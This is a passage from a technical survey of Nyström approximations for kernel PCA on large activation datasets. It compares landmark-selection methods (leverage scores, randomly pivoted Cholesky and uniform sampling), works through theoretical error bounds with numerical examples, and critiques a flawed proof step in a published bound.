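Σ over landmarks of ⟨φ(z), w⟩² / p ≥ ½ Σ over all activations of ⟨φ(x_i), w⟩² − ½λ

If w is at right angles to every landmark image, the left side is zero, so the sum over all activations, which is their total squared length along w, is at most λ. The spectral error is the largest such sum, so it is also at most λ.

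An idealised example shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose a million activations form 1,000 tight clusters of 1,000, with similarity 1 within a cluster and 0 between clusters. K has 1,000 eigenvalues equal to 1,000, and the rest are zero. One landmark per cluster would make the approximation exact. But all the leverage scores are equal, so sampling by leverage score is uniform sampling. With 1,000 random landmarks, the probability of missing any particular cluster is 0.37. Hitting every cluster takes about 7,500 draws on average.

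For kernel PCA with r components, set λ to ε/r times the sum of the eigenvalues after the r-th. The limit r‖K − K̃‖/n on the gap then equals ε times the error of exact kernel PCA, so

error of Nyström kernel PCA ≤ (1 + ε) × error of exact kernel PCA

Musco and Musco show that on the order of (r/ε) log(r/(δε)) landmarks are enough for a (1 + ε) guarantee for kernel PCA in the Frobenius norm, the square root of the summed squared distances. The number of activations does not appear in the formula, so ten million activations need no more landmarks than one million.

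The constants are too large to be useful for choosing m in practice. With r = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the proof requires about 370,000 landmarks.

### Recursive sampling

Computing the scores from their definition takes about n³ operations, which is the cost that the Nyström method is supposed to avoid. Musco and Musco estimate them from progressively larger random subsets:

1. Keep each activation with probability 1/2, then halve the result in the same way until only a few thousand remain. Starting from a million, eight halvings leave about 3,900.
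2. Use the smallest subset as landmarks for the next larger one. Estimate the score of each activation there as (3/2λ) · [k(x, x) − k_m(x)ᵀ (K_mm + λI)^{-1} k_m(x)].
3. Sample new landmarks from that larger subset, using the estimated scores in the rule above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the next larger subset, until the landmarks come from the full set.

The bracket in step 2 measures how much of φ(x) can't be reconstructed from the current landmarks, so activations that are reconstructed badly get high scores. During the recursion, each landmark also carries a weight of 1/√p, where p is its probability of selection. The estimated scores tend to be too high, since an activation is harder to reconstruct when fewer others are available. Inflated scores don't harm accuracy because they can only add landmarks, and Musco and Musco prove that they don't add too many.

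Each level has about half as many activations as the one above it, so all the levels together take about twice as much computation as the top one. The total is of order nm kernel evaluations and nm² other operations, the same order as Nyström kernel PCA itself. A practical version takes the number of landmarks as input and computes λ from the data.

On Covertype, a dataset of 581,012 points with 54 features, recursive sampling needed 650 landmarks to bring the spectral error down to 1, while uniform sampling needed 3,800. On the YearPredictionMSD dataset, where the leverage scores were nearly equal, recursive sampling was only slightly more accurate than uniform sampling, and it was slower.

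*Interpretable Self-Supervised Learning via Representer Landmarks and Nyström Approximation* (2025) instead estimates the scores by solving linear systems in K + λnI for a set of random vectors. The solver multiplies by the full kernel matrix at every iteration, so the computation grows with n² and is not practical for millions of activations. The factor of n in λnI reflects a different convention for λ, which matters when comparing thresholds between papers.

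### Randomly pivoted Cholesky

*Randomly pivoted Cholesky* (Chen, Epperly and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simpler method that needs no threshold or recursion. The method picks landmarks one at a time, choosing each activation with probability proportional to its squared distance from the span of the landmarks already picked.

1. Set d_i = k(x_i, x_i) for every activation, and start an empty table F with n rows.
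2. Pick an activation x_s with probability d_s / Σ d_i. This is the next landmark.
3. Compute the similarities g between x_s and all n activations. Subtract the part that earlier landmarks already explain, which is F times the s-th row of F.
4. Add g / √g_s to F as a new column.
5. Subtract the square of each entry in the new column from the matching d_i. Return to step 2 until there are m landmarks or Σ d_i is small enough.

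At every stage, FFᵀ is the Nyström approximation for the current landmarks and d_i is the squared distance from φ(x_i) to their span. The average of the d_i is therefore the current error, tr(K − K̃)/n, and the program can stop when it reaches a chosen level.

A one-line calculation explains why the rule works. Picking x_s changes the unexplained part of the kernel matrix from K to K − K e_s e_sᵀ K / K_ss, where e_s is the vector with a 1 in position s and zeros elsewhere. The probability of this is K_ss / tr(K), so the K_ss cancels and the expected result is

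K − K² / tr(K)

In the expected matrix, each eigenvalue ℓ_j shrinks to ℓ_j(1 − ℓ_j / tr(K)). The largest eigenvalues shrink by the largest fraction, even though the program never computes an eigenvector.

The main theorem compares the landmark span with the best possible subspace of some dimension q. Let η be the share of tr(K) that this best subspace misses. On average over the random choices,

E tr(K − K̃) ≤ (1 + ε)(ℓ_{q+1} + … + ℓ_n) whenever m ≥ q/ε + q log(1/(εη))

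The theorem holds for every kernel matrix, and the user doesn't have to choose q or ε in advance. In the worst case, every landmark-based method needs at least q/ε landmarks, so there is little room for improvement. The logarithm log(1/η) is usually modest, and Chen and colleagues found values between 2.4 and 26 across 20 benchmark datasets.

In the example with 1,000 equal clusters, every activation in a cluster has d_i = 0 once the cluster contains a landmark. Each pick therefore lands in a new cluster, and exactly 1,000 landmarks are enough.

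The theorem concerns the span of all m landmarks, while kernel PCA keeps only r directions within it. By the trace limit on the gap, the expected error of the final subspace is at most

(ℓ_{r+1} + … + ℓ_n)/n + (1 + ε)(ℓ_{q+1} + … + ℓ_n)/n

With q = r, this allows slightly more than twice the error of exact kernel PCA. A larger q reduces the second term but requires more landmarks.

The method takes (m + 1)n kernel evaluations, almost the minimum for a Nyström approximation. Memory is a bigger obstacle. F is as large as K_nm, which takes 164 GB for 10 million activations and 4,096 landmarks, and the program cannot discard F in batches because it uses the earlier columns to compute each new one. The user can reduce F to 1.6 GB by choosing the landmarks from a random subset of 100,000 activations, and then run Nyström kernel PCA on the full set. The theorem then covers only the subset, but the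 user can still compute the exact error on all 10 million.

Picking landmarks one at a time is also slow on modern hardware. A block version picks many at once. With blocks of 50, it was 20 times faster on 100,000 points with a Gaussian kernel. It usually loses little accuracy, but on one benchmark its error was about a million times higher. Chen and colleagues report that an accelerated version, from a follow-up paper by Epperly, Tropp and Webber, fixes this problem.

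### Uniform sampling and coherence

Uniform sampling is still the most common way to choose landmarks because it costs almost nothing, according to *Adaptive Nyström for Gaussian Process Regression* (2026), which warns that it can give poor approximations unless m is large. Whether it works depends on how evenly the activations share the main directions. Gittens and Mahoney (2013), in *Revisiting the Nyström Method for Improved Large-Scale Machine Learning*, measure this with the coherence of K. Put the top q eigenvectors of K side by side in an n by q matrix U. Then

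coherence = (n/q) × the largest squared length of any row of U

The coherence is 1 when every activation contributes equally to the top q directions, and it reaches its maximum of n/q when one of those directions involves only one activation. *Matrix Coherence and the Nystrom Method* (2014) proves a bound for uniform sampling when K has low rank and low coherence. Gittens and Mahoney note that researchers disagree about whether real data have low coherence. Some found nearly uniform leverage scores, while others found scores so uneven that uniform sampling was inappropriate.

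Chen and colleagues give a weaker bound that does not involve coherence. For a Gaussian kernel, m uniform landmarks satisfy

E tr(K − K̃)/n ≤ (q − 1)/m + (1 + 1/m)(ℓ_{q+1} + … + ℓ_n)/n

With 4,096 landmarks and q = 100, the average squared distance to the landmark span is at most about 0.024 more than the error of the best 100-dimensional subspace. This guarantee is useful if the best subspace's error is 0.2, but not if it is 0.001.

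The table compares how many landmarks different proofs require for a trace error within a factor 1 + ε of that of the best q-dimensional subspace. The last column uses q = 100, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.01.

| Landmark selection | Landmarks that suffice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for any method, worst case | q/ε | 1,000 |
| Randomly pivoted Cholesky | q/ε + q log(1/(εη)) | 1,700 |
| Uniform, when all k(x, x) are equal | (q − 1)/(εη) + 1/ε | 99,000 |
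| Ridge leverage scores | 65(q/ε + q) log((4/η)(q/ε + q)) | 930,000 |

The figure for leverage scores guarantees little for a set of a million activations. Chen and colleagues suspect that their proof technique exaggerates the difference, and their measurements support this. They took 10,000 points from each of the 20 datasets and chose 1,000 landmarks. Leverage-score sampling beat uniform sampling every time, and randomly pivoted Cholesky beat both.

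The size of the advantage varied widely. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, the relative trace error was 0.121 for uniform sampling, 0.110 for leverage scores and 0.106 for randomly pivoted Cholesky, compared with 0.058 for the best possible approximation of the same rank. On the cod_rna dataset, whose eigenvalues fall much faster, uniform sampling had more than 100 times the error of randomly pivoted Cholesky. Careful selection therefore matters most when a few landmarks can reach high accuracy.

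### A rare cluster

Average error can hide the complete loss of a small group of activations. Suppose that 100 of a million activations are nearly identical to each other and far from all the rest, and that the kernel is Gaussian. A uniform sample of 1,000 landmarks misses all 100 with probability

(1 − 10⁻⁴)^1000 ≈ 0.90

The squared distance from each missed activation to the landmark span is at most 1, so together the missed activations add at most 100/10⁶ = 10⁻⁴ to the average error, which is too little to notice in an overall error of 0.17.

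The spectral error does reflect this loss. Let D² be the squared distance from each of the 100 images to the landmark span. Since the images are nearly the same, their components outside the span are too, so K − K̃ contains a 100 by 100 block whose entries are all about D² and whose largest eigenvalue is about 100D². If the landmarks miss the cluster, D² is close to 1 and the spectral error is about 100. A bound of λ = 10 on the spectral error rules this out, because it limits D² to about 0.1.

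Sampling by leverage score achieves this by favouring the small cluster. With λ = 10, each of its 100 members has a score of 1/(100 + 10) ≈ 0.009, compared with about 0.00001 for a member of a tight cluster of 100,000. The theorem's oversampling factor, 16 log(d_eff/δ), is about 184 for d_eff = 1,000 and δ = 0.01. This would select all 100 members, although one would be enough. A factor of 5 would select four or five on average and miss the small cluster about 1% of the time.

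Randomly pivoted Cholesky is unlikely to find the cluster until it has explained most of the other activations. If their average squared distance from the landmark span has fallen to 0.01, their squared distances total about 10,000, and the next pick lands in the cluster with probability 100/10,100, or about 1%. A few hundred more picks will almost certainly include a member of the cluster. But if the average stays near 0.5, the probability per pick is 0.0002, and 1,000 picks find the cluster about 18% of the time. The same number of uniform picks would find it about 10% of the time.

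Even with a landmark in the cluster, the final subspace may not represent the cluster. The cluster carries only 10⁻⁴ of the total squared length, so kernel PCA will drop its direction unless the r-th component captures less than that. Exact kernel PCA would drop it too, so a theorem about the gap between the exact and Nyström methods can't guarantee that the direction is kept.

Anyone looking for rare behaviour should therefore check k(x, x) − ‖ψ(x)‖² for individual activations as well as on average. The missed cluster would show up as 100 values close to 1, and the user could add one of its members as a landmark.

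### How bandwidth sets the effective dimension

All these guarantees depend on how fast the eigenvalues of K fall. For a Gaussian kernel, the eigenvalues sum to n, and the bandwidth σ determines how that total is divided among them. The example of 1,000 equal clusters shows how much this division can vary. The last column gives the error of exact kernel PCA without centring.

| Bandwidth σ | Kernel matrix K | Non-negligible eigenvalues | d_eff at λ = 10 | Error with 1,000 components |
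|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far below the distances within clusters | Nearly the identity | 10⁶ eigenvalues of 1 | 91,000 | 0.999 |
| Between the cluster size and the separation | 1,000 blocks of ones | 1,000 eigenvalues of 1,000 | 990 | 0 |
| Far above all distances | Nearly all ones | One eigenvalue of 10⁶ | 1 | Nearly 0 |

With a very narrow kernel, each activation has its own direction in feature space, so 1,000 components can represent only 1,000 of the million activations. Exact kernel PCA fails just as badly, so no choice of landmarks can help. The theorems still hold, but their bounds are not useful. The Nyström error is within a factor 1 + ε of the exact error because both are about 0.999. A spectral error of at most 1 is also uninformative, since an approximation with no landmarks achieves it.

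A very wide kernel has the opposite problem. When σ is large compared with all the distances,

k(x, y) ≈ 1 − ‖x − y‖² / 2σ²

Centring removes the constant and every term that depends on only one of the two activations, which leaves (x − μ)·(y − μ)/σ², a scaled linear kernel on the centred activations. The components therefore approach those of linear PCA, and nearly all the centred variance lies in at most d directions.

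Without centring, the reconstruction can look excellent simply because a large σ makes all the images nearly identical. Suppose σ is ten times the typical distance between activations. Two typical activations then have a similarity of e^(−1/200) ≈ 0.995, and a single landmark leaves an average squared distance of 1 − 0.995² ≈ 0.01, so it appears to explain 99% of the data. But the average squared distance from the images to their mean is only about 0.005, so replacing every image with the mean would have been more accurate. A user should compare the centred error with the total centred variance, which is easy to estimate from random pairs of activations.

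The useful bandwidths lie between these extremes, but it may not be obvious where. *Scalably computing metric magnitude* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with the kernel exp(−t‖x − x′‖), whose matrices generally have no good low-rank approximation. The Nyström approximation was accurate at only one value of t, and there was no clear way to find that value in advance. This result may not apply to the Gaussian kernel, whose eigenvalues tend to fall faster because it lacks the other kernel's sharp peak at zero distance.

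For a Gaussian kernel, exact kernel PCA on 10,000 randomly chosen activations is fast enough to repeat at several bandwidths. If the eigenvalues barely fall at a given bandwidth, adding landmarks will not make the Nyström approximation accurate there.

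## Guarantees for new activations drawn independently

A monitor or steering method applies the subspace to new activations, so the relevant error is the population reconstruction error R(V). Sterge and colleagues proved the first bound on this error for Nyström kernel PCA. They assume an i.i.d. sample, but activations from tokens in the same context are not i.i.d. The assumption is more plausible when the sample has one activation from each of many randomly chosen contexts.

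### The theorem

Let X be a random activation. The feature-space counterpart of the covariance matrix is the second-moment operator C, defined by

⟨w, Cw⟩ = E ⟨φ(X), w⟩²

for every direction w. Let v_1, v_2, … be its eigenvectors and λ_1 > λ_2 > … its eigenvalues, which sum to the average of k(X, X). This average is 1 for a Gaussian kernel. No r-dimensional subspace has a population error below λ_{r+1} + λ_{r+2} + …, the sum of the remaining eigenvalues.

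The theorem also involves a threshold t > 0 and two quantities that depend on it:

N_C(t) = Σ λ_i / (λ_i + t)

N_{C,∞}(t) = max over x of Σ ⟨φ(x), v_i⟩² / (λ_i + t)

N_C(t) is the effective dimension of the distribution. The sum in the second formula measures how hard the activation x is to reconstruct. This sum is the population version of n times the ridge leverage score of x, with the previous section's threshold λ equal to nt. Its average over the distribution is N_C(t), and its maximum is N_{C,∞}(t).

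Let κ be the largest possible value of k(x, x), let log be the natural logarithm, and suppose the user picks m landmarks uniformly at random. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the subspace V of the first r Nyström components satisfies

R(V) ≤ N_C(t) · (6λ_r + 42t)

provided that n > 3 and

- (9κ/n) log(n/δ) ≤ t ≤ λ_1
- m ≥ max(67, 5N_{C,∞}(t)) · log(4κ/(tδ))

Neither n nor m appears in the bound itself. They matter because they limit how small t can be.

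For landmarks sampled by leverage score, the same bound holds with probability at least 1 − 3δ. The required number of landmarks depends on the average difficulty instead of the maximum: m ≥ max(334, 78T²N_C(t)) · log(8n/δ), where T is the factor by which the estimated scores may differ from the true ones. The sample size conditions are also slightly stricter.

The theorem has four main assumptions:

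- The activations are i.i.d.
- The kernel is bounded, so κ is finite. A Gaussian kernel has κ = 1. For a linear or polynomial kernel, κ depends on the longest activation the model can produce, so massive activations would raise both n and m.
- The images average to zero in feature space. The proof never uses this assumption, so the theorem holds for the uncentred error whatever the mean is, but the λ_i are then not variances.
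- The eigenvalues are distinct, and the kernel matrix has full rank. Exact duplicates violate the rank condition. Sterge and Sriperumbudur say of their own, similar theorem that distinct eigenvalues only simplify the notation and proofs.

### The proof, and where it uses independence

The first step shows that the sample resembles the distribution. Write C_n for the operator that averages over the n activations in hand, so that ⟨w, C_n w⟩ is the mean of ⟨φ(x_i), w⟩². With probability at least 1 − δ, every unit direction w satisfies

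|⟨w, C_n w⟩ − ⟨w, Cw⟩| ≤ ½ (⟨w, Cw⟩ + t)

If the sampled activations have very small components along a direction on average, new activations therefore do too, up to an error of order t. This step requires independent activations because it compares an average of n random terms with its expected value, using an inequality that applies to independent terms.

The second step shows that the landmark span captures the directions in which C is large. With probability at least 1 − δ, every unit vector w orthogonal to all the landmark images satisfies ⟨w, Cw⟩ ≤ 2t. The argument comes from *Less is More* (Rudi, Camoriano and Rosasco, 2015), which used it for kernel regression. A random subset of an i.i.d. sample is also i.i.d., so the average squared projection onto w over the landmarks must be close to its average over the distribution, ⟨w, Cw⟩. The landmark average is zero, so ⟨w, Cw⟩ must be small.

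The independence assumption in this step is unnecessary. *Linear quadratic control of nonlinear systems with Koopman operator learning* (2024) restates the lemma for a fixed dataset, with C_n in place of C, so the only randomness is in the choice of landmarks, as in the theorems of the previous section.

The third step shows that keeping only r components loses little. Along any unit direction in the landmark span orthogonal to those components, the sample's mean squared projection is at most λ̃_{r+1}, the amount the next Nyström component would have captured. Sterge and colleagues bound λ̃_{r+1} by ℓ_r/n + ‖K − K̃‖/n, the r-th sample eigenvalue plus the spectral error. Both bounds follow from linear algebra and hold for any data. Replacing ℓ_r/n with the population eigenvalue λ_r relies on the first step, which requires the activations to be drawn independently.

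Combining the second and third steps, every unit direction w outside V satisfies

⟨w, C_n w⟩ + t ≤ 3λ_r + 21t

The population error sums the contributions of all directions outside V, and there may be infinitely many. To bound this sum, the proof multiplies the bound for the worst direction by N_C(t), which is roughly the number of directions with non-negligible variance. The first step contributes another factor of 2, so the bound becomes N_C(t)(6λ_r + 42t).

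The same argument gives better constants with two changes:

- The published proof splits the error into a part outside the landmark span and a part inside it, then applies (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b². The two parts are at right angles, so by Pythagoras the factors of 2 are unnecessary.
- K − K̃ has no negative eigenvalues, so λ̃_{r+1} is at most ℓ_{r+1}/n. There is no need to add the spectral error.

Under the same conditions, the bound becomes N_C(t)(3λ_{r+1} + 12t).

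### Rare activations and the worst case for uniform sampling

The number of uniform landmarks depends on N_{C,∞}(t), which a single unusual kind of activation can determine. Suppose a group of nearly identical activations has total probability p and is far from all others under a Gaussian kernel. The sum for each activation in the group is 1/(p + t). This is about 9,100 when p = 10⁻⁴ and t = 10⁻⁵, even if the average N_C(t) is a few hundred. The sum approaches 1/t as p falls towards zero.

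This is also the worst case, because N_{C,∞}(t) never exceeds κ/t, as Rudi and colleagues note. This quantity is a maximum over every activation the distribution can produce, including kinds absent from the sample. A user therefore cannot determine it from the data, and the safe choice is to assume κ/t.

*A Bound on the Maximal Marginal Degrees of Freedom* (Dommel, 2024) proves a much smaller bound for smooth kernels, including the Gaussian. If the data fill a d-dimensional cube with a density bounded above and away from zero, then N_{C,∞}(t) is at most a constant times (log(1/t))^{2d} for small t. This bound grows very slowly as t shrinks, but exponentially with d. At t = 0.0004, with the constant set to 1, it is about 61 for d = 1 and about 3,700 for d = 2, which is worse than 1/t = 2,500. It is useless for d = 4,096. Activations that lie near a curve or surface have fewer effective dimensions,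 but they do not fill a cube, and Dommel says that the method does not extend easily to other domains.

### Rates of convergence

Sterge and colleagues derive rates from the theorem by assuming that the eigenvalues decay polynomially or exponentially and letting the number of components r grow with n, at a speed set by a parameter θ > 0. For polynomial decay, λ_i is of order i^(−α) with α > 1, and r = n^(θ/α). For exponential decay, λ_i is of order e^(−τi), and r = (θ/τ) log n. In both cases λ_r is of order n^(−θ). The table omits constant factors.

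| Decay | θ | Error bound, exact and Nyström | Uniform landmarks | Leverage-score landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | below 1 | n^(−θ(1−1/α)) | n^θ log n | n^(θ/α) log n |
| Polynomial | 1 or more | (log n / n)^(1−1/α) | (n / log n) log(n / log n) | n^(1/α) (log n)^(1−1/α) |
| Exponential | below 1 | n^(−θ) log n | n^θ log n | (log n)² |
| Exponential | 1 or more | (log n)² / n | (n / log n) log(n / log n) | log n · log(n / log n) |

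The polynomial rows are easier to interpret in terms of r. When θ is below 1, uniform sampling needs on the order of r^α log n landmarks, and leverage-score sampling needs on the order of r log n. With α = 2, r = 100 and n = 10 million, these are about 160,000 and 1,600 landmarks, ignoring constant factors.

Once θ reaches 1, uniform sampling needs almost as many landmarks as there are activations. For n = 10 million, (n / log n) log(n / log n) is 8.3 million, or 83% of the dataset. Leverage-score sampling still needs far fewer landmarks than n. With α = 2 and this n, θ reaches 1 at about 3,200 components. Beyond θ = 1, the guaranteed error stops improving because sampling error outweighs the benefit of further components.

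The landmark counts for uniform sampling are large because they are derived by replacing N_{C,∞}(t) with κ/t. Uniform sampling therefore needs n^θ log n landmarks even when the eigenvalues decay exponentially and the effective dimension is only of order log n.

Sterge and colleagues conclude that Nyström sampling saves computation without losing statistical accuracy. The rates fully support this for polynomial decay with θ below 1, where the best possible r-dimensional subspace has an error of the same order, so neither exact nor Nyström kernel PCA could achieve a faster rate. In the other three rows, the upper bounds for the two methods match but exceed the error of the best subspace, so the methods could still differ in accuracy.

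### Working out the constants

Rates omit constants, which matter for anyone who wants a number. Take a Gaussian kernel, so κ = 1, and eigenvalues λ_i = 6/(π²i²), which sum to 1. Set δ = 0.05, so that the bound holds with probability at least 90%. The effective dimension is then very close to

N_C(t) ≈ (√(6/t) − 1) / 2

At t = 0.01, the effective dimension is 11.7. In the worst case, N_{C,∞}(t) = 1/t, and the theorem requires 500 × log(8,000) ≈ 4,500 landmarks. The bound is then at least 11.7 × 0.42 = 4.9. This is uninformative, because every activation's image in feature space has length one, so even an empty subspace has an error of only 1.

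Even with enough components to make λ_r negligible, the bound falls below 1 only when t is less than about 0.00038, which requires about 160,000 landmarks. At d = 4,096, Nyström kernel PCA with that many landmarks would need about 1,600 times as much computation as linear PCA, and each m by m matrix would occupy about 100 GB.

The next table gives the requirements for 100 components.

| Threshold t | N_C(t) | Activations required | Uniform landmarks required | Bound on R(V) |
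|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12 | 11,000 | 4,500 | 4.9 |
| 0.001 | 38 | 133,000 | 56,000 | 1.6 |
| 0.00036 | 64 | 397,000 | 171,000 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 122 | 1.6 million | 680,000 | 0.56 |
| 0.0000087 | 415 | 21 million | 9.2 million | 0.30 |

The last row gives the theorem's lowest bound for 100 components. Lowering t further raises the bound, because N_C(t) keeps growing and multiplies the fixed term 6λ_r. More data or computation therefore cannot bring the guaranteed error below 0.30. The best 100-dimensional subspace has an error of 0.006, 50 times smaller.

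For these eigenvalues, the smallest bound is about 30/r and the smallest possible error is about 0.61/r, so their ratio is about the same for any number of components. The theorem therefore gives the correct rate, but its bound is too loose to estimate the actual error.

Most of the looseness comes from the constants 6 and 42. If both were 1, the smallest bound would be only about three times the best error. The sharper version above, with constants 3 and 12, falls below 1 at about 10,000 landmarks instead of 160,000. Its smallest value for 100 components is 0.11, which is still 19 times too high.

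The worst-case estimate of N_{C,∞}(t) also increases the number of landmarks required. If every activation were equally hard to reconstruct, N_{C,∞}(t) would equal N_C(t), and 3,800 uniformly sampled landmarks would be enough at t = 0.00038. Leverage-score sampling avoids the worst case, but its constants cancel most of the benefit. With a million activations and exact scores, it requires about 91,000 landmarks at the same threshold. If the scores are accurate to within a factor of 2, it requires about 365,000.

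For real activations, λ_r and N_C(t) are also unknown. Sterge and colleagues point out that the sample's effective dimension d_eff, with its threshold set to nt, can replace N_C(t) if the user adds a term of order 1/(nt), again only up to constants. *Sampling-based Nyström Approximation and Kernel Quadrature* (2023) proves a better error bound for the Nyström approximation under i.i.d. sampling, but it is aimed at numerical integration and does not measure the error of an r-dimensional PCA subspace.

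### The centred version

Sterge and Sriperumbudur extended the theorem to centred kernel PCA, which is the version most users would run. They get an unbiased estimate of the covariance operator Σ from differences between pairs of images:

Σ̂ = (1 / (2n(n − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} (φ(x_i) − φ(x_j)) (φ(x_i) − φ(x_j))ᵀ

The mean cancels in each difference. But pairs that share an activation are not independent, even when the activations themselves are independent, so Sterge and Sriperumbudur needed a different inequality for the first step of the proof. That inequality still assumes an i.i.d. sample.

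Now let the λ_i be the eigenvalues of Σ. With probability at least 1 − 11δ,

λ_{r+1} + λ_{r+2} + … ≤ R(V) ≤ 6N_Σ(t)(λ_{r+1} + 9t) + (32κ/n) log(2/δ)

The last term is the cost of estimating the mean. It is negligible for large samples, at about 0.00002 for 10 million activations.

The landmark condition is much stricter. In addition to the earlier requirement, m must be at least (140κ/t) log(8/(tδ)), where the uncentred version has 5 in place of 140. Holding the probability at 90% also requires δ ≈ 0.009. With the same eigenvalues as before, the bound falls below 1 only with about 9.2 million landmarks drawn from at least 14.5 million activations. This theorem has no leverage-score version; Sterge and Sriperumbudur left that to future work.

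They also work out when the method is faster than an iterative solver. For polynomial decay, the solver's time of order n²r becomes n^(2+θ/α). Nyström kernel PCA with n^θ log n landmarks takes about n^(1+2θ), ignoring logarithms. The Nyström version is therefore faster only if

θ < α / (2α − 1)

which is the same as r < n^(1/(2α−1)). With α = 2 and n = 10 million, the limit is about 215 components. Between 215 and about 3,200 components, Nyström kernel PCA can still match the accuracy of exact kernel PCA, but with the number of landmarks in the theorem it would be slower than the solver. Counting kernel evaluations would again favour the Nyström method.

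### The weaker norm for comparing with random Fourier features

Reconstruction error in the original feature space is not defined for random Fourier features, so Sterge and Sriperumbudur compare the two methods by treating the image of each activation x as a function, y ↦ k(x, y), and subtracting its mean. They then average the squared difference between this centred function and its reconstruction over the activation distribution P, which gives the squared L²(P) norm of the difference.

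If we ignore the error in estimating the mean, the L²(P) error is the average squared error in using the r retained components to estimate the centred similarity of two new activations, X and Y, drawn independently. Both methods produce such an estimate, so their errors can be compared.

The smallest possible L²(P) error with r components is

λ_{r+1}² + λ_{r+2}² + …

The L²(P) error squares the eigenvalues, so directions with small eigenvalues contribute much less to it. In the example with λ_i = 6/(π²i²), the best 100-dimensional subspace misses 0.6% of the total in the feature-space norm but only 0.00003% in the L²(P) norm. Missing the rare cluster from the previous section adds 10⁻⁴ to the feature-space error but only 10⁻⁸ to the L²(P) error. A small L²(P) error therefore doesn't show that the subspace captures rare behaviour.

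In this norm, the Nyström bound is

36N_Σ(t)(λ_{r+1} + 9t)² + (32κ²/n) log(2/δ)

The bound for random features has a similar form but includes an extra term, (256κ²/M_r) log(2/δ), where M_r is the number of features. With 4,096 features, κ = 1 and δ = 0.05, this term alone is 0.23, more than half of the total of 0.4 that the components are meant to explain in the example.

The extra term also affects the rates. For polynomial decay and r below n^(1/(2α−1)), both methods can match the error rate of the best subspace. On the order of r^α log n landmarks are enough for the Nyström method, while random features need r^(2α−1) features. With α = 2, r = 100 and n = 10 million, that is about 160,000 landmarks and 1 million features, again ignoring constants.

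Sterge and Sriperumbudur conclude that the Nyström method is better, but they caution that their proofs show only that each number is sufficient. Either method might work with a much smaller number, so the comparison does not establish that random features are less efficient in practice.

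## A bound computed from the sampled points alone

The guarantees so far depend on eigenvalues of the full kernel matrix or of the distribution, which a user of the Nyström method doesn't know. Hallgren proposes a bound on the gap between the empirical errors of Nyström and exact kernel PCA. Computing it requires only the m landmarks and takes time of order m³. However, the proof misapplies a concentration inequality, and the bound can be too small when n is much larger than m, as it usually is for activation sets.

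### The formula

Let ν_1 ≥ ν_2 ≥ … be the eigenvalues of K_mm/m, κ the largest possible value of k(x, x), and δ the allowed probability of failure. Let g_j be the distance from ν_j to the nearest neighbouring eigenvalue. Define

D = 2κ √(log(2/δ)) · √(n − m) / n

D_j = min(1, (2D / g_j)²)

Hallgren's Theorem 3 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ ν_1D_1 + … + ν_rD_r + D · max(D_1, …, D_r)

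D is meant to be at least as large as the distance between the landmarks' covariance and the full dataset's covariance. D_j is then at least as large as the share of component j that the landmarks miss. If g_j is below 2D, D_j equals 1 and the component contributes its whole eigenvalue to the bound, as if the landmarks had missed it entirely.

The theorem assumes that the images average to zero in feature space and that κ is finite. For a polynomial kernel, Hallgren suggests dividing k(x, y) by √(k(x, x) k(y, y)). This scales every image to length one but changes the feature space.

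With a million activations, 1,000 landmarks, 90% confidence and a kernel bounded by 1, D is about 0.0035, so the bound is informative for a component only if its eigenvalue gap exceeds about 0.007. If the landmark eigenvalues are 6/(π²i²), as in the previous section's example, the fifth eigenvalue is 0.0074 above the sixth, but the sixth is only 0.0045 above the seventh. The bound is therefore informative for only the first five components. For those five together it is 0.039, compared with an error of 0.110 for exact kernel PCA, which would be a useful guarantee if the bound were correct.

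### The five steps of the proof

As in the previous section, C_n is the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over all n activations. C_m is the same average over the landmarks. The distance between them is the Hilbert–Schmidt norm of their difference, which is the square root of the sum of its squared eigenvalues.

1. **Eigenvector angles.** Let θ_j be the angle between the j-th eigenvectors of C_n and C_m. The gap is at most the sum of (ℓ_j/n) sin²θ_j over the first r components, where the ℓ_j are the eigenvalues of K.
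2. **Davis–Kahan.** This theorem limits how far an eigenvector can turn when a matrix changes. In the version from Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, sin θ_j is at most 2‖C_n − C_m‖ / g_j. Only the eigenvalue gaps of one of the two matrices appear, so the landmarks' own gaps are enough.
3. **Lidskii.** Lidskii's inequality limits how far eigenvalues can move. Hallgren uses it to replace the unknown ℓ_j/n with ν_j, at a cost of ‖C_n − C_m‖ · max D_j.
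4. **Splitting the covariance.** Let C_rest be the average over the n − m activations that are not landmarks. Then C_n − C_m = ((n − m)/n)(C_rest − C_m).
5. **Hoeffding.** A version of Hoeffding's inequality for vectors is supposed to show that ‖C_rest − C_m‖ is at most 2κ√(log(2/δ)) / √(n − m), with probability at least 1 − δ.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are sound apart from one boundary case. Hallgren sets the eigenvalue after ν_m to −∞, but in feature space the next eigenvalue of C_m is 0. Yu and colleagues use −∞ only after the last dimension of the whole space. Hallgren's choice matters only when r = m, but with a single landmark it makes the bound exactly zero, which would mean that one random activation always gives the best component.

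Step 3 is missing a factor of √r. Morrison, in *Lidskii's inequality*, gives the general result that the p-th powers of the eigenvalue shifts sum to no more than the p-th powers of the eigenvalues of the difference. The Hilbert–Schmidt norm corresponds to p = 2, so it limits the sum of squared shifts. The proof needs the sum of the shifts themselves, which for r components can be as large as √r times that norm.

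### The error in the Hoeffding step

Step 5 has a more serious problem. The inequality comes from Pinelis (2012), in *Optimum bounds for the distributions of martingales in Banach spaces*, and it applies to martingales, which are running sums whose next term always averages to zero given the earlier terms. Hallgren applies it to the n − m terms

Y_i = φ(x_i)φ(x_i)ᵀ − C_m

Once the landmarks are known, C_m is fixed and Y_i averages to C − C_m, which is not zero. Here C is the population version of C_n. Hallgren argues that the Y_i average to zero over repeated draws of the landmarks. That is true for i.i.d. data, but every Y_i then contains the same random C_m, so the terms are not independent. Averaging them removes the fluctuations of the other activations but leaves the error in C_m.

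The landmark average fluctuates at rate 1/√m, however many other activations there are. For i.i.d. activations, the mean of ‖C_n − C_m‖² is exactly

(1/m − 1/n) · (E k(X, X)² − ‖C‖²)

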